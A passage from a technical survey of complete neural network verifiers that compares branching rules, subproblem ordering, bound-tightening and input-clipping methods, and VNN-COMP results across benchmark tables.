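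The backward pass shows why the choice is poor. At the root, the inequality is f(x) ≥ −0.25. Making neuron 2 active changes the inequality to f(x) ≥ −1.75 + 1.5x, so the constant falls by 1.5. The score takes the absolute value of this change, so it counts the fall as an improvement.

### Filtered Smart Branching

De Palma and colleagues improved the choice in two steps. Their rule, Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), first replaces the maximum in the score with a minimum, min{0, λb}. It then uses the scores only to draw up a shortlist, and tests each shortlisted split:

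1. In each layer, shortlist the neuron with the highest minimum-based score and the neuron with the highest backup score. They may be the same neuron.
2. For each shortlisted neuron, compute a quick bound for both children, using the better of CROWN and Wong and Kolter's method.
3. Split the neuron whose worse child has the highest bound.

The Base network has three layers of ReLUs, so FSB tests at most 6 neurons instead of thousands and computes 12 pairs of quick bounds.

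| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the constant, inactive child | +1 | +0.5 |
| Change in the constant, active child | +1 | −1.5 |
| BaBSR score | 1 | 1.5 |
| Minimum-based score | 1 | 0.5 |
| Backup score | 1 | 0 |
| Quick bound of the worse child | −0.25 | −4.75 |

Neuron 1 now ranks highest on both scores, so it is the only neuron on the shortlist, and FSB finishes with 3 subproblems. If FSB had also tested neuron 2, the quick bounds in the last row would still have been better for neuron 1.

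De Palma and colleagues describe the minimum as a way to favour splits that improve both children. In this example, it instead helps by replacing, for neuron 2, the size of the fall in the active child with the size of the rise in the inactive one. The scores are rough estimates with or without the minimum, so it is worth testing the shortlist before splitting.

### Changing only the branching rule

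De Palma and colleagues compared four branching rules on the OVAL benchmark. Every run used the proximal method for the final bounds and recomputed the intermediate bounds after each split.

One of the rules was the graph neural network that Lu and Kumar trained to imitate strong branching. It takes the structure of the verified network as its input and falls back on BaBSR's score when its own choice works poorly. De Palma and colleagues retrained it with the proximal method's bounds. Each cell gives the average time, the average number of subproblems and the share of timeouts after an hour:

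| Branching rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR score | 823 s; 146,700; 20% | 524 s; 67,496; 11% | 234 s; 15,443; 4% |
| Minimum-based score | 704 s; 125,989; 17% | 300 s; 38,477; 6% | 256 s; 13,573; 4% |
| Graph network | 634 s; 92,904; 14% | 275 s; 25,337; 6% | 88 s; 3,959; 1% |
| FSB | 546 s; 85,434; 12% | 247 s; 20,324; 6% | 32 s; 1,702; 0% |

FSB was the fastest on all three networks and needed no training. On Deep it was seven times as fast as the BaBSR score.

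On Base, the gain comes from solving more properties. FSB solved 88 of the 100, and the BaBSR score solved 80. Without the timeouts, the average time is about 130 seconds with either. The properties that only FSB solved were probably harder than average, so FSB may still have been faster on the ones both solved.

Changing the maximum to a minimum was enough to cut the time on Wide by over 40%. On Deep, it reduced the number of subproblems but increased the time, because the new score tended to choose neurons in earlier layers, where a split forces the verifier to recompute the intermediate bounds of more layers. The quick tests in FSB saved more time than this recomputation added.

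These tests took negligible time next to the proximal method's 100 iterations per subproblem. They take a larger share when the final bounds are quick to compute, but FSB has still become the usual choice in α,β-CROWN. On Base, β-CROWN averages 226 seconds with BaBSR's rule and 118 with FSB.

### Looking two splits ahead

FSB scores a split only by its immediate children. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats FSB as the simplest case of a more general method, which tries a split, then a further split in each child, and scores the results together. This takes much more computation, so the verifier uses it only near the top of the tree, where a bad split affects the most subproblems, and then returns to a faster rule.

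The paper tests the idea in two verifiers that measure progress differently. In Marabou, the score counts how many other neurons each trial fixes as active or inactive. If one child fixes a neurons and the other fixes b, the score is

ab/(a + b + 1).

The formula favors splits that fix neurons in both children. A split that fixes 5 neurons in each child scores about 2.3, while one that fixes 9 in one and 1 in the other scores about 0.8. In α,β-CROWN, the score measures how much the trials tighten the bounds and combines the two children's results in a similar way. The trials can also yield lemmas about other neurons, but only the Marabou version uses them.

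Lookahead, with BaBSR's rule as the fallback, raised the number of problems Marabou solved on the NAP benchmark from 30 to 47 out of 235. On four MNIST networks with 500 problems each, the changes were smaller, at +9, −1, +5 and +6. These counts include both proofs and counterexamples.

The trials save time only on hard problems. On an easy NAP problem, they increased the time from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds. On a hard problem from another benchmark, they took 7 seconds and reduced the total time from 538 to 66 seconds.

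α,β-CROWN already used FSB, so it had less to gain. It used lookahead for the first five rounds of branching, with 15 candidate neurons in each. On properties that hold and require branching, the average time fell by 8% to 22%, depending on the network:

| Network | Proofs: FSB | Proofs: lookahead | Time: FSB | Time: lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 90 | 90 | 23.3 s | 19.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 19 | 20 | 69.5 s | 64.3 s |
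| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 32 | 32 | 19.1 s | 15.1 s |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 47 | 47 | 19.8 s | 16.5 s |
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 107 | 107 | 14.8 s | 11.5 s |
| TinyImageNet | 116 | 117 | 26.1 s | 22.7 s |

Lookahead solved two more problems in total, and both were proofs. It found no additional counterexamples.

### Using the false alarm

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) splits the neuron whose relaxation contributes most to the error at the spurious counterexample. The rules described so far do not use the counterexample's location.

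Bound propagation provides a suitable point at almost no extra cost, namely the corner of the input box that minimises a·x + c. If this point is not a real counterexample, the verifier scores each unstable neuron with a negative coefficient A by

|A| × (height of the triangle's top edge − height of the ReLU),

with both heights measured at the input that the neuron receives at this point. All other neurons score zero.

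Suppose two neurons have the same coefficient, one with bounds of −2 and 18 and the other with bounds of −4 and 4. If their inputs at the chosen point are 8 and 0, the gaps are 1 and 2, so the rule splits the second neuron even though the first has a much wider range.

The rule ignores neurons with positive coefficients because α-CROWN can adjust the slopes of their lower lines, whereas the upper line changes only after a split or with tighter intermediate bounds. On the Base problems that both versions solved, including the lower gaps raised the average number of subproblems from 578 to 43,855.

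The running example shows a weakness. With one input, the corners are x = −2 and x = 2. At both, the top edge of neuron 1's relaxation touches the ReLU, so the neuron's score is zero. The linear program's minimiser, x = 1, would give the right answer, since the gap there is 0.5. The problem is probably less serious for images, because a corner of a box with thousands of dimensions rarely puts a particular neuron at the end of its range.

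The paper builds the rule into α,β-CROWN and compares it with BaBSR's rule and FSB. Each cell gives the average time, the average number of subproblems and the share of timeouts:

| Branching rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR score | 41 s; 63,474; 5% | 25 s; 33,533; 3% | 9.8 s; 1,699; 0% |
| Gap at the false alarm | 29 s; 48,757; 4% | 31 s; 52,884; 4% | 7.1 s; 8; 0% |
| FSB | 26 s; 34,936; 3% | 20 s; 19,768; 2% | 10.3 s; 6; 0% |

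On Deep, the new rule nearly matched FSB's tree size without any trial splits, and was faster. On Wide, a few very hard problems made its average worse than the BaBSR score's, but its median time was 3.0 seconds, against 3.4 for FSB and 4.4 for the BaBSR score. It therefore suits typical problems, while FSB works better on the hardest ones. The figures combine proofs and counterexamples, so they don't show whether the rule helps more with one than the other.

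### Learning from earlier searches

A verifier that checks many properties of one network could learn which splits work well. Swisa and Katz use reinforcement learning to train an agent to choose splits by trial and error. The agent picks a ReLU and which of its phases to explore first, based on each unstable ReLU's bounds, its scores under existing rules, and a few facts about the search, such as the current depth.

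After a split, the agent receives a penalty once the search below that split is complete:

penalty = (splits made below this point) / (2ᵏ − 1),

where k is the number of ReLUs still undecided. The denominator is the number of splits in a complete tree. This makes the penalty very small near the top of the tree. With 50 undecided ReLUs, even a million splits give a penalty of about one billionth, so the agent may learn little from its most important choices.

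Learning from scratch did not work, so Swisa and Katz first trained the agent for 5,000 splits to imitate existing rules, then let it explore for another 40,000. Training took about two hours on roughly 5% of the queries.

They tested the agent in Marabou on the aircraft networks, with an hour per query. One set of queries checked the networks' safety properties, and the other checked whether small changes to the input could alter the advice. All methods used the Pseudo-Impact rule for the first three levels of the tree, which favours ReLUs whose earlier splits helped most. Polarity favours ReLUs whose bounds are most evenly balanced around zero.

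| Branching rule | Safety: proofs | Safety: counterexamples | Robustness: proofs | Robustness: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 105 | 42 | 2,595 | 253 |
| Polarity | 103 | 40 | 2,574 | 252 |
| BaBSR score | 104 | 41 | 2,550 | 244 |
| Pseudo-Impact | 84 | 23 | 2,319 | 88 |

The learned rule produced two more proofs and two more counterexamples than Polarity on the safety queries, and 21 more proofs and one more counterexample on the robustness queries. Its average time was 10% lower on the safety queries and 6% lower on the robustness queries.

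The agent averaged far fewer solver iterations than Pseudo-Impact on both query sets. Compared with the BaBSR score, it needed 11% fewer on the robustness queries but 8% more on the safety queries. It needed 5% to 6% more than Polarity on both sets, so its advantage in time over Polarity seems to come from faster iterations. The comparison doesn't include a rule that, like FSB, tests splits before choosing one. FSB, which needs no training, beat a trained rule in De Palma and colleagues' experiments.

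### Which subproblem first?

BaBSR and the verifier by De Palma and colleagues both explore the subproblems with the lowest bounds first. This quickly raises the lowest bound in the tree, which is useful if the verifier may have to stop early. The lowest bound is also a clue to where a counterexample might be.

If the property holds, the order in which the verifier explores subproblems should make little difference to the total work. It has to discard every leaf, and the leaves are the same in any order as long as each bound and split depends only on its own subproblem. Shared cuts and learned clauses break this condition, because exploring one subproblem early can help the verifier discard others. If the property is false, the verifier can stop at the first counterexample, so a good order may let it skip most of the tree.

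Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, present Oliva, which looks for counterexamples first. It gives each open subproblem a score:

½ × depth/K + ½ × bound/(lowest bound),

where K is the number of ReLUs in the network. The reasoning is that a deep subproblem has less relaxation left, so a negative bound there is more likely to mean a real violation. A greedy version always expands the subproblem with the highest score. A second version borrows from simulated annealing, a search method that makes many random choices at first and fewer later, so that it can escape from a misleading score.

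The depth term has little influence on large networks. On Base, it adds only 0.003 to the score of a subproblem at depth 20, while the other term can add up to 0.5. The greedy version therefore comes close to exploring the subproblem with the lowest bound first, as BaBSR already did. Oliva's baseline instead explores subproblems in the order they were created.

Both this baseline and Oliva use the same linear programming relaxation and the same branching rule. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, the greedy version solved far more of the OVAL problems:

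| Network | Problems | Order of creation | Oliva, greedy | Oliva, annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers | 100 | 96 | 95 | 99 |
| MNIST, 4 hidden layers | 78 | 65 | 67 | 53 |
| OVAL Base | 173 | 42 | 154 | 159 |
| OVAL Deep | 143 | 33 | 92 | 87 |
| OVAL Wide | 196 | 40 | 131 | 112 |

The greedy version had a median speedup of 2.2, but results ranged from 81 times as fast to 50 times as slow. Zhang and colleagues report that Oliva is particularly efficient on false properties, as expected from the argument about order. The experiment shows that creation order is a poor choice for such properties, but it doesn't measure how much Oliva improves on taking the lowest bound first.

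### Skipping to the boundary between verdicts

Along any path down the tree, the bound usually rises until it reaches zero, and the verifier can then discard the subproblem. Earlier bounds on the path are inconclusive by themselves. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid computing them. Their method, BMiner, adds several splits at once and looks for the first subproblem on the path that it can discard.

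One version doubles the number of additional splits (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) until the bound is positive, then repeatedly halves the range. The other version estimates where the bound will cross zero. For example, if the bound is −1 at the root and −0.5 after five splits, it tries ten splits next. Once BMiner has found the boundary, it adds to its list the untested sibling of every subproblem on the path.

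In α,β-CROWN a split can also lower the bound, but Ren and colleagues found that the bound rose or stayed level in at least 96.6% of splits on each network. A split that lowers the bound can misdirect the search for the boundary, but it cannot cause a false proof, because BMiner discards subproblems only on the basis of valid bounds.

Skipping the subproblems above the leaves can avoid at most half the bound computations on the same tree, because a finished tree with N discarded leaves has N − 1 subproblems above them. BMiner may also build a worse tree, because it chooses several neurons from one set of FSB scores and cannot adapt the later choices to the earlier splits.

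Ren and colleagues compared BMiner with α,β-CROWN and Oliva on 500 problems, with 1,000 seconds for each. These are the totals over five networks:

| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 284 | 44 |
| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 |
| BMiner, doubling | 366 | 8 |
| BMiner, estimating | 373 | 12 |

The estimating version reduced α,β-CROWN's time by 17% to 29% on average, depending on the network, and by 45% in the best case. The doubling version reduced it by only about 4%. For most of the additional problems that BMiner solved, the result was a proof.

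Oliva found six times as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but 80 fewer proofs. Its exploration order is unlikely to explain the shortfall in proofs. Oliva solves a linear program for each subproblem, so the comparison also reflects a difference in bounding methods. All the tools ran on a machine with eight processor cores, although α,β-CROWN is designed for a GPU.

An exploration order that favours subproblems likely to contain counterexamples is most useful when attacks fail to find one. In Davis and Wu's tests, α,β-CROWN's initial attack left no counterexamples for a better order to find. Running Oliva's order inside α,β-CROWN on false properties that the attack fails to disprove would show how much the order itself contributes.

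## How should time be divided between tighter bounds and more subproblems?

A verifier's running time is roughly the number of subproblems multiplied by the average time for each. Tighter bounds reduce the number of subproblems but increase the time spent on each, so they help only if the number falls by a larger factor than the time per subproblem rises. The table compares four verifiers on the OVAL Base network, and its last column is the time divided by the number of subproblems. BaDNB (Branch and Dual Network Bound) is the complete verifier that De Palma and colleagues built around the proximal method and FSB. The β-CROWN figures come from Wang and colleagues.

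| Verifier | Average time | Average subproblems | Timeouts | Time per subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with Gurobi | 1,352 s | 7,014 | 25% | 0.19 s |
| BaDNB | 309 s | 38,497 | 7% | 0.008 s |
| BaBSR with plain propagation | 2,418 s | 725,628 | 66% | 0.003 s |
| β-CROWN with FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% | 0.0006 s |

Total solving time depends on both the number of subproblems and the time spent on each. Gurobi needed the fewest subproblems but was still slow. Plain propagation spent less time on each subproblem than BaDNB did, but took eight times as long overall.

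These ratios are only a rough guide. Gurobi ran on six processor cores, BaDNB and plain propagation on an older GPU, and β-CROWN on a newer one. Timeouts also dominate the averages. The 66 properties that plain propagation did not settle account for 2,376 seconds of its 2,418-second average, so the last column mostly reflects speed during hour-long runs.

The time per subproblem varies between networks even for one verifier. On the Deep network, β-CROWN with FSB averaged 41 subproblems in 5.7 seconds, or 0.14 seconds each. That is about 240 times its time per subproblem on Base, although Deep has only about twice as many ReLUs. This is probably because β-CROWN spends a fixed time on the root and then processes subproblems in batches of up to 1,024, so a search this small leaves the batches almost empty.

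In a full binary tree, saving one split on every path halves the number of subproblems. A method that takes k times as long per subproblem must therefore save log₂ k levels of splits to break even. In the table, Gurobi takes 340 times as long per subproblem as β-CROWN, so its bounds would have to save eight or nine levels. This is harder on larger networks. Gurobi took 24 times as long per subproblem as BaDNB on Base, but on a CIFAR-10 network with 16,643 ReLUs it averaged 40 seconds per subproblem, about 400 times as long as BaDNB.

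### Intermediate bounds only at the root

The time for each subproblem is spent choosing a split, updating the intermediate bounds and computing the final bound. Computing the final bound took most of the time when it was done with a linear programming solver. With a faster solver, updating the intermediate bounds took a large share of the time.

A split can tighten both the lower and upper bound of every neuron in later layers. After a split in the first layer, BaBSR recomputes 2,248 bounds for each child on Base and 9,416 on Deep.

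BaDNB computes intermediate bounds once, at the root, and keeps them throughout the tree. De Palma and colleagues tested this choice with the proximal method and FSB held fixed. Each cell gives the average time, the average number of subproblems and the share of timeouts:

| Intermediate bounds | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals and Wong–Kolter, after every split | 527 s; 94,959; 11% | 246 s; 21,429; 6% | 31.5 s; 1,704; 0% |
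| CROWN and Wong–Kolter, after every split | 385 s; 56,824; 7% | 248 s; 15,750; 6% | 17.95 s; 490; 0% |
| CROWN and Wong–Kolter, root only | 329 s; 97,219; 7% | 230 s; 43,953; 6% | 11.41 s; 534; 0% |

On Deep, skipping the updates increased the number of subproblems by 9% but cut the time by 36%. On Wide, the number of subproblems almost tripled, but the time still fell slightly. Part of that increase comes from the six properties that timed out with or without the updates, since a faster verifier processes more subproblems in the same hour.

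In the top two rows, the verifier does update its intermediate bounds. Computing them with CROWN instead of intervals made them tighter, which reduced the number of subproblems on every network and nearly halved the time on Deep. On Wide, it removed a quarter of the subproblems but saved no time.

### When to run more solver iterations

BaDNB also varies how long its solver works on each subproblem. Later iterations usually improve the bound less than earlier ones, and splits deep in the tree usually improve it less than splits near the root. De Palma and colleagues argue that at some depth, extra iterations become a better use of time than extra splits.

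The verifier has several settings, each with more iterations than the one before, and starts with the fastest. It keeps three estimates:

- i is the expected gain from one more split. It is a running average of how much the bound rose from parent to child on the way to the subproblem with the lowest bound in the current batch.
- g is the amount by which the next setting raises the bound of a test subproblem, the first one that the search reaches at depth 4.
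- k is the number of times as long the next setting takes.

BaDNB moves to the next setting when the expected gain from a split falls below g/k, where g is how much the next setting raises the test bound and k is how many times longer it takes. For example, if the next setting takes twice as long and raises the test bound by 0.1, BaDNB switches once a split is expected to gain less than 0.05.

This rule is cautious compared with the tree-size estimate that the mixed version of Active Set uses. By that estimate, an extra gain of g shrinks the tree by a factor of 2^(g/i), so the slower setting is worthwhile as soon as this factor exceeds k. In the example, that happens once i falls below 0.1, but BaDNB does not switch until 0.05, when the factor is already four. Some caution is reasonable because the estimate is rough.

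Compared with the bottom row of the table above, the rule cut the number of subproblems by 60% on Base, 74% on Wide and 31% on Deep, but it cut the time by only 6%, 28% and 8%. The time on Wide fell from 230 to 166 seconds by De Palma and colleagues' own figures, a saving of 28%, although they report 40%. Timeouts on Wide dropped from six to four, which is enough to account for the whole 64-second fall.

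### Clipping the input region

Fixed intermediate bounds become more wasteful as the search goes deeper. After twenty splits a subproblem may cover a small part of the input region, while most of its neurons still have ranges computed for the whole region. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) describes a fast method for updating these ranges. The method is now part of α,β-CROWN.

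The running example shows the benefit when the verifier splits neuron 2 first. With the root's intermediate bounds, both children have a bound of −0.25. But the split is also a constraint on the input:

- If neuron 2 is active, x lies in [1, 2]. Neuron 1 is then active too, so f(x) = x − 0.75, which is at least 0.25.
- If neuron 2 is inactive, x lies in [−2, 1]. Neuron 1 is still unstable, but its upper bound falls from 2 to 1. Its triangle gives f(x) ≥ 1.25 − (x + 2)/3, which is also at least 0.25.

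Clipping the input therefore proves the property with 3 subproblems instead of 7, even though the verifier chose the worse split.

With several inputs, a constraint usually cuts the input box at a slant. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, x₁ in [−1, 2] and x₂ in [−2, 1], and two hidden neurons:

ẑ₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6, ẑ₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7, f = ReLU(ẑ₁) − ReLU(ẑ₂).

Suppose the verifier makes the first neuron inactive, so x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 ≤ 0. Relaxed clipping finds the smallest box that contains all the remaining points that satisfy this constraint. To find the limit for each input variable, it sets the others to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy and solves for that variable. Setting x₂ = 1 gives x₁ ≤ 1, and setting x₁ = −1 gives x₂ ≥ 5/7. Over this smaller box, the upper bound on ẑ₂ falls from 5 to about −2.7. Both neurons are then inactive,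 so f is zero and the property holds for this child.

Complete clipping applies the constraint to each neuron's bound directly, with a Lagrange multiplier like the ones β-CROWN uses for splits. With a multiplier of 5, the terms in x₁ cancel:

ẑ₂ ≤ ẑ₂ − 5(x₁ − 7x₂ + 6) = 34x₂ − 37 ≤ −3.

This is the exact maximum. Relaxed clipping gave a looser bound because its box includes the corner (1, 5/7), which violates the constraint.

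For a neuron in a deeper layer, the split constraint is not linear in the network's input x, but the root's backward pass has already produced a linear upper bound on the neuron's pre-activation, ẑ ≤ a·x + c. If the split requires ẑ ≥ 0, every input in the subproblem must satisfy a·x + c ≥ 0, and the verifier can use this linear constraint for clipping.

### Why clipping is fast

After relaxed clipping, the verifier keeps the linear bounds from the root and evaluates them over the smaller box. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, where repeating the full propagation can take 10 seconds per subproblem, while reevaluating the root bounds takes 0.3 seconds.

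Complete clipping takes longer because it solves a separate problem for each bound it tightens. With one constraint, the bound is a piecewise-linear function of a single multiplier, and its slope changes only where the coefficient of some input reaches zero. Sorting these points and finding where the slope changes sign gives the best multiplier exactly. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time, which may not reach the optimum but still gives a valid bound.

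On one aircraft query, this took 0.0028 seconds per round. Gurobi, limited to ten steps, took 2.47 seconds and had about the same average error. The GPU solver PDLP stopped without a usable bound in 81% of calls when limited to one step and in 38% when limited to twenty.

### Splitting inputs or neurons

Clipping also works when the verifier splits the input region instead of a ReLU. An input split gives each child subproblem a smaller input box, so a new propagation pass can tighten every neuron's bounds without split multipliers. The efficiency of input splitting depends mainly on the number of inputs.

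If a first-layer neuron gives equal weight to all its inputs, halving the range of one input narrows the neuron's interval by a tenth in the aircraft networks, which have 5 inputs, but by only about 0.016% for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072. Halving every range once produces 32 subproblems for the aircraft networks and 2³⁰⁷² for the image. A ReLU split can remove the relaxation error of an important neuron in one step, however many inputs the network has.

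With input splitting, the verifier can also derive constraints from the inequality for the output. CROWN's root inequality for the running example is f(x) ≥ 0.25 − x/2. Its minimum is −0.75, so it does not prove the property for the whole input range, but it does for every x up to 0.5. The verifier only has to examine [0.5, 2]. Neuron 1 is active there, and a slope of ½ on neuron 2 gives f(x) ≥ 0.25, which completes the proof without a split.

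The tighter root inequality, f(x) ≥ −0.25, would not have helped. Its bound is constant and negative, so it doesn't prove the property for any input, and clipping can't use it to remove any of the input region. An inequality with a worse minimum can sometimes rule out more of the region.

Zhou and colleagues split the box first and then use the parent's inequality to clip each half. This removes more of the box than clipping it before the split, because the other inputs can compensate less.

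Relaxed clipping becomes weaker as the number of inputs grows. For a single input between −1 and 1, the constraint x ≤ 0 removes half the box. For two such inputs, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 also rules out half the region, but the smallest box containing the remaining half is still the original box. Complete clipping, the version Zhou and colleagues used for image networks with ReLU splits, can still use the constraint.

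### Fewer subproblems without less time

The table shows results for three competition benchmarks with few enough inputs for input splitting. Each cell gives the total time for the properties proved and the number of subproblems in millions:

| Method | Controllers (lsnc) | Aircraft (acasxu) | Computer systems (nn4sys) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 115 s; 142.3 | 281 s; 7.2 | 1,581 s; 4.4 |
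| Relaxed | 98 s; 66.4 | 150 s; 2.6 | 1,166 s; 2.3 |
| Relaxed and complete | 84 s; 5.3 | 169 s; 1.5 | 2,846 s; 2.1 |

Relaxed clipping saved time on all three benchmarks. Adding complete clipping further reduced the number of subproblems on all three, but saved time only on the controllers. There it cut the number of subproblems by 96% but the total time by only 27%, because the average time per subproblem rose about twentyfold. On nn4sys, adding complete clipping took more than twice as long as using relaxed clipping alone.

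Clipping helped more on harder problems. On the easier aircraft queries, the full method halved the number of subproblems, but the average time rose from 1.03 to 1.10 seconds. One hard query that timed out without clipping took 7 seconds with it. The longest runs checked the stability of a neural controller for a small drone. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN did not finish within three days. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours and the full method in 22. On a larger version of the task, only the full method finished, in 29 hours.

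With ReLU splits, Zhou and colleagues added clipping to β-CROWN. Each cell gives the share of problems proved, the average number of subproblems and the average time:

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | β-CROWN with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 45.5%; 12,621; 5.3 s | 45.5%; 1,037; 1.4 s |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 42.0%; 6,109; 4.0 s | 43.0%; 4,462; 4.2 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5%; 1,536; 8.2 s | 63.0%; 153; 6.6 s |
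| TinyImageNet | 67.5%; 831; 8.7 s | 70.0%; 188; 9.5 s |
| Vision transformer | 59.0%; 150; 22.0 s | 61.0%; 85; 10.8 s |

Each average covers only the problems that version proved. Clipping proved more problems in every row except the first, and the additional ones were probably harder than average, so the table may understate clipping's effect. On CIFAR-100, clipping removed 90% of the subproblems but saved only a fifth of the time, perhaps because the work at the root takes most of the time on networks this large.

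The number of neurons to refine also trades tighter bounds against speed. The verifier ranks the unstable neurons in each layer with a score based on BaBSR's and applies complete clipping only to the highest-ranked ones. On TinyImageNet, refining 20 neurons per layer took an average of 342 subproblems and 15.1 seconds. Refining all unstable neurons reduced the subproblems to 278 but increased the time to 22.7 seconds.

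On CNN-A-Mix, refining every neuron cut the number of subproblems by more than two thirds but doubled the time and caused a timeout. Refining 20 neurons per layer left the average time almost unchanged, at 4.24 seconds against 4.20 without clipping, although Zhou and colleagues report savings of up to 19%. On the controllers benchmark, by contrast, refining each additional sixth of the neurons reduced the total time, from 13.4 seconds with none refined to 7.7 with all.

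### Batches and memory

A GPU is efficient only if it has enough subproblems to process at once, and its memory limits how many fit. On a GPU with 24 GB, Wang and colleagues used batches of 4,096 subproblems for the CIFAR-10 CNN-A networks, 1,024 for Base and 8 for a residual network. With only 8 per batch, a verifier can't make up for loose bounds by processing many subproblems, so it needs tighter bounds.

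Computing tighter bounds can also use more memory, which reduces the number of subproblems that fit in a batch. The memory needed for complete clipping grows with the product of the number of subproblems, the number of neurons in the largest layer, and the number of constraints. Saving memory is therefore another reason to refine only some of the neurons.

Near the root, few subproblems are open and much of the GPU is idle, so work that can run in parallel, such as refining more neurons or testing more candidate splits, takes little extra time. Extra solver iterations add more time because they must run one after another. BaDNB's rule for adding iterations does not depend on how full the batch is.

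Open subproblems also take up memory. β-CROWN stops its search when their number reaches a set limit, so a verifier with loose bounds may run out of memory before it runs out of time.

### Stopping early

If every split raises the bound by a similar amount, doubling the running time adds only one level to a full tree, so going from ten seconds to an hour adds eight or nine. This may help explain why β-CROWN settled over 90% of the OVAL properties within ten seconds but left 3% of the Base properties and 2% of the Wide ones undecided after an hour.

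A user who needs only a good lower bound can therefore stop early without losing much. Wang and colleagues stopped β-CROWN after about three minutes per image on two networks. For all 100 images tested on each network, its bound was tighter than that of SDP-FO, which took about three hours.

Stopping the dual solver early in each subproblem can also make counterexamples harder to find, because BaDNB tests the last input the solver reached, which may be a worse guess than the linear program's exact minimiser. This matters little if an attack has already searched for counterexamples.

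### Which choice suits which problem

Fast, loose bounds work best when each split still raises the bound substantially and the GPU can hold hundreds or thousands of subproblems. Most OVAL properties meet both conditions. Tighter bounds become worthwhile when splits barely raise the bound, when only a few subproblems fit in memory, or when the search would otherwise run for hours, as with the drone controller.

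Computing intermediate bounds once, at the root, is a good default for convolutional networks. Relaxed clipping is worth adding when the network has few inputs, since it takes little time and helped on all three benchmarks with input splitting. Complete clipping suits small networks with difficult properties. On large image networks, the results support limiting it to about 20 neurons per layer.

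Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as controllers and networks that issue aircraft advisories, while ReLU splitting suits networks that take images. For networks between these extremes, a verifier could try both for a few seconds and compare how fast each raises the lowest bound.

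## How much faster have complete verifiers become, and where do they still fail?

On the OVAL Base network, the average time per property fell from 1,352 seconds with BaBSR, the 2020 verifier built on Gurobi, to 4 seconds with GCP-CROWN in 2022. The table compares whole verifiers, which differ in their bounds, branching rules and treatment of intermediate bounds. Each cell shows the average time and the share of properties that timed out after an hour. The "solved only" column excludes timeouts from the Base average.

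| Verifier | Base | Base, solved only | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with Gurobi | 1,352 s; 25% | about 600 s | 1,237 s; 17% | 783 s; 7% |
| BaDNB | 309 s; 7% | about 60 s | 166 s; 4% | about 10 s; 0% |
| β-CROWN with FSB | 118 s; 3% | about 10 s | 78 s; 2% | 5.7 s; 0% |
| GCP-CROWN | 4.1 s; 0% | 4.1 s | 3.0 s; 0% | 3.9 s; 0% |

From the first row to the last, the speedup is about 330 times on Base, 410 on Wide and 200 on Deep. Timeouts make these ratios too small, because a run that would have taken a week counts as one hour. The choice of problems probably makes them too large, since Lu and Kumar set each perturbation size so that the property would be hard for BaBSR in particular. Some of the speedup also comes from hardware, since only BaBSR ran without a GPU.

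De Palma and colleagues also ran BaDNB on two larger CIFAR-10 networks, with 16,643 and 49,411 activations, about 5 and 16 times as many as Base. Both were trained with COLT, which combines adversarial training with convex relaxations, one layer at a time. On the smaller network, Gurobi could process about 90 subproblems in an hour, enough for a full binary tree five levels deep, while BaDNB could process about 36,000, enough for fourteen levels.

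### Why papers disagree about the same baseline

Two papers can report very different times for the same verifier on the same network. β-CROWN with FSB averages 118 seconds on Base in the table above, but 26 seconds in the 2026 paper on counterexample-guided branching. Both report 3% timeouts. With a one-hour limit, those timeouts alone would add 108 seconds to the average, so the newer paper must have used a limit of under 15 minutes or left timeouts out of the average.

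Running times also depend on the set of properties. In the 2020 experiments, BaBSR with Gurobi took two and a half times as long on the "medium" Base properties as on the "easy" ones. Oliva's experiments used a larger set of Base problems with a shorter time limit.

Even with the same properties and time limit, one borderline case can shift the average time. The decomposition with BaBSR's branching rule averaged 207 seconds on Deep in one of De Palma and colleagues' tables and 234 in another. The second table has one more timeout, which can raise the average by as much as 36 seconds.

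### The annual competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition avoids most of these problems because its organisers run every tool themselves. They presented the latest results in Lisbon in July, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report them in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits for one benchmark should total at most six hours. Teams choose among three Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. One has 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, and the other two have fewer cores and a GPU. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools ran on the machine with the newer GPU, which has 24 GB of memory.

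A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and 0 for no verdict, and it loses 150 for a wrong verdict. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. A benchmark with 12 problems therefore counts as much as one with 1,080. Since 2025 there has been no bonus for speed, so the ranking measures how many problems a tool settles within the limits.

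The participants also propose the benchmarks and vote on them. Benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for form the "regular track", and the others form an "extended track". Teams may tune their tools for each benchmark, so the results show how well a verifier can perform when its developers choose the settings. The NeuralSAT team instead uses the same settings for every benchmark.

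### Who leads, and by how much

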